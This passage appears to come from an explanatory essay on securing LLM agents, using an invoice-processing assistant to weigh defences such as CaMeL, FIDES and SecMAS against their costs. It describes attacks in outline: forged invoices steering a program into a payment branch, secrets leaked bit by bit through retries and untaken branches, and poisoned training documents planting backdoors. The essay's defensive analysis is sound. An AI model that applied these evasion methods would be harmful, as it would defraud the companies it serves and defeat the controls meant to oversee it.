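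Approvals are probably the main source of delay too, as an invoice that needs a clerk to sign it off may wait until Monday. Extra model calls take seconds but cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 desktop computer tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $11.57 with an added consistency check, or about 32 and 68 cents per task. That is a small expense for processing a €9,800 invoice, but the provider of a free chatbot with millions of users could hardly afford it.

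Restrictions also make agents worse at working together. Peigné and colleagues named this effect in their 2025 paper *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but also make collaboration less efficient and lower task performance. The four-field report in the invoice assistant shows how this can happen. It has no room for an attacker's instruction, but the mail reader also can't use it to mention that the letterhead looked wrong.

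### False evidence

All these designs control what untrusted data can make a system do, but they cannot verify whether the data is true. FIDES, for example, does not stop an e-mail from manipulating the quarantined model into writing an empty summary. The planner then sends that summary as planned, without violating any rule.

A forged invoice doesn't need to contain an instruction either. If it quotes a real order and the right amount, it passes step 4 above, and the company may pay Hartmann for goods that never arrived. Peters-Gill and colleagues call a related effect branch steering. Outside data can't add a branch to a multi-CaMeL program, but it can determine which existing branch the program takes. If only one branch makes a payment, a dishonest supplier may be able to get paid by steering the program into it.

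The same weakness can leak secrets. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking can miss information that a program reveals by *not* taking a branch. CaMeL also retries after a failure, and each attempt can leak one bit through whether a rule blocked it, so repeated retries can reveal a whole secret. Garby and colleagues' own language tracks labels through every operation and makes each endorsement visible in the code, so a reviewer can at least find where someone decided to trust something. An agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on banking tasks.

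Redundancy sometimes helps against false answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes SecMAS, a method in which several agents do each subtask independently. It converts their answers into numerical representations of meaning and picks the one most similar to a sufficiently large group of the others. If most of the agents are honest, a few hostile ones can't easily change the result. But five honest agents that read the same forged letter will agree on the same false account, and running them costs five times as much as running one. The verifier that reads the original source has a similar limit, because it can't catch a forgery without a visible flaw.

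The remaining defence is to check claims against evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as a delivery record. Labels help by showing which claims rest only on an outsider's word.

### Signed data and records of origin in training

The digital signatures that Berghoff and colleagues recommended would stop some attacks on training, because they show who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If a trusted publisher signs a data set and somebody later swaps a page in it, the signature no longer matches.

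Signatures don't protect against poison that was present before signing. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would have carried a valid signature if the publisher had collected them unknowingly, and so would a model with a backdoor that its developer never discovered.

Records of origin are more useful after something has gone wrong. If the invoice assistant's log keeps each case's label and the name of whoever confirmed the payment, the company can leave unconfirmed cases out of the next training round. When a false payment comes to light, it can also find every mail reader trained on that case and return to an earlier version. The drawbacks are a smaller training set, weighted towards the cases that clerks had time to check, and sometimes having to retrain a model. The records must also exist beforehand, and a downloaded base model seldom comes with them.

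The labels in FIDES don't extend to training. Costa and colleagues assume that the models are trustworthy, so their guarantee wouldn't cover a planner with a backdoor. A poisoned mail reader is less of a problem in the rebuilt assistant, because the program already treats everything the mail reader writes as untrusted.
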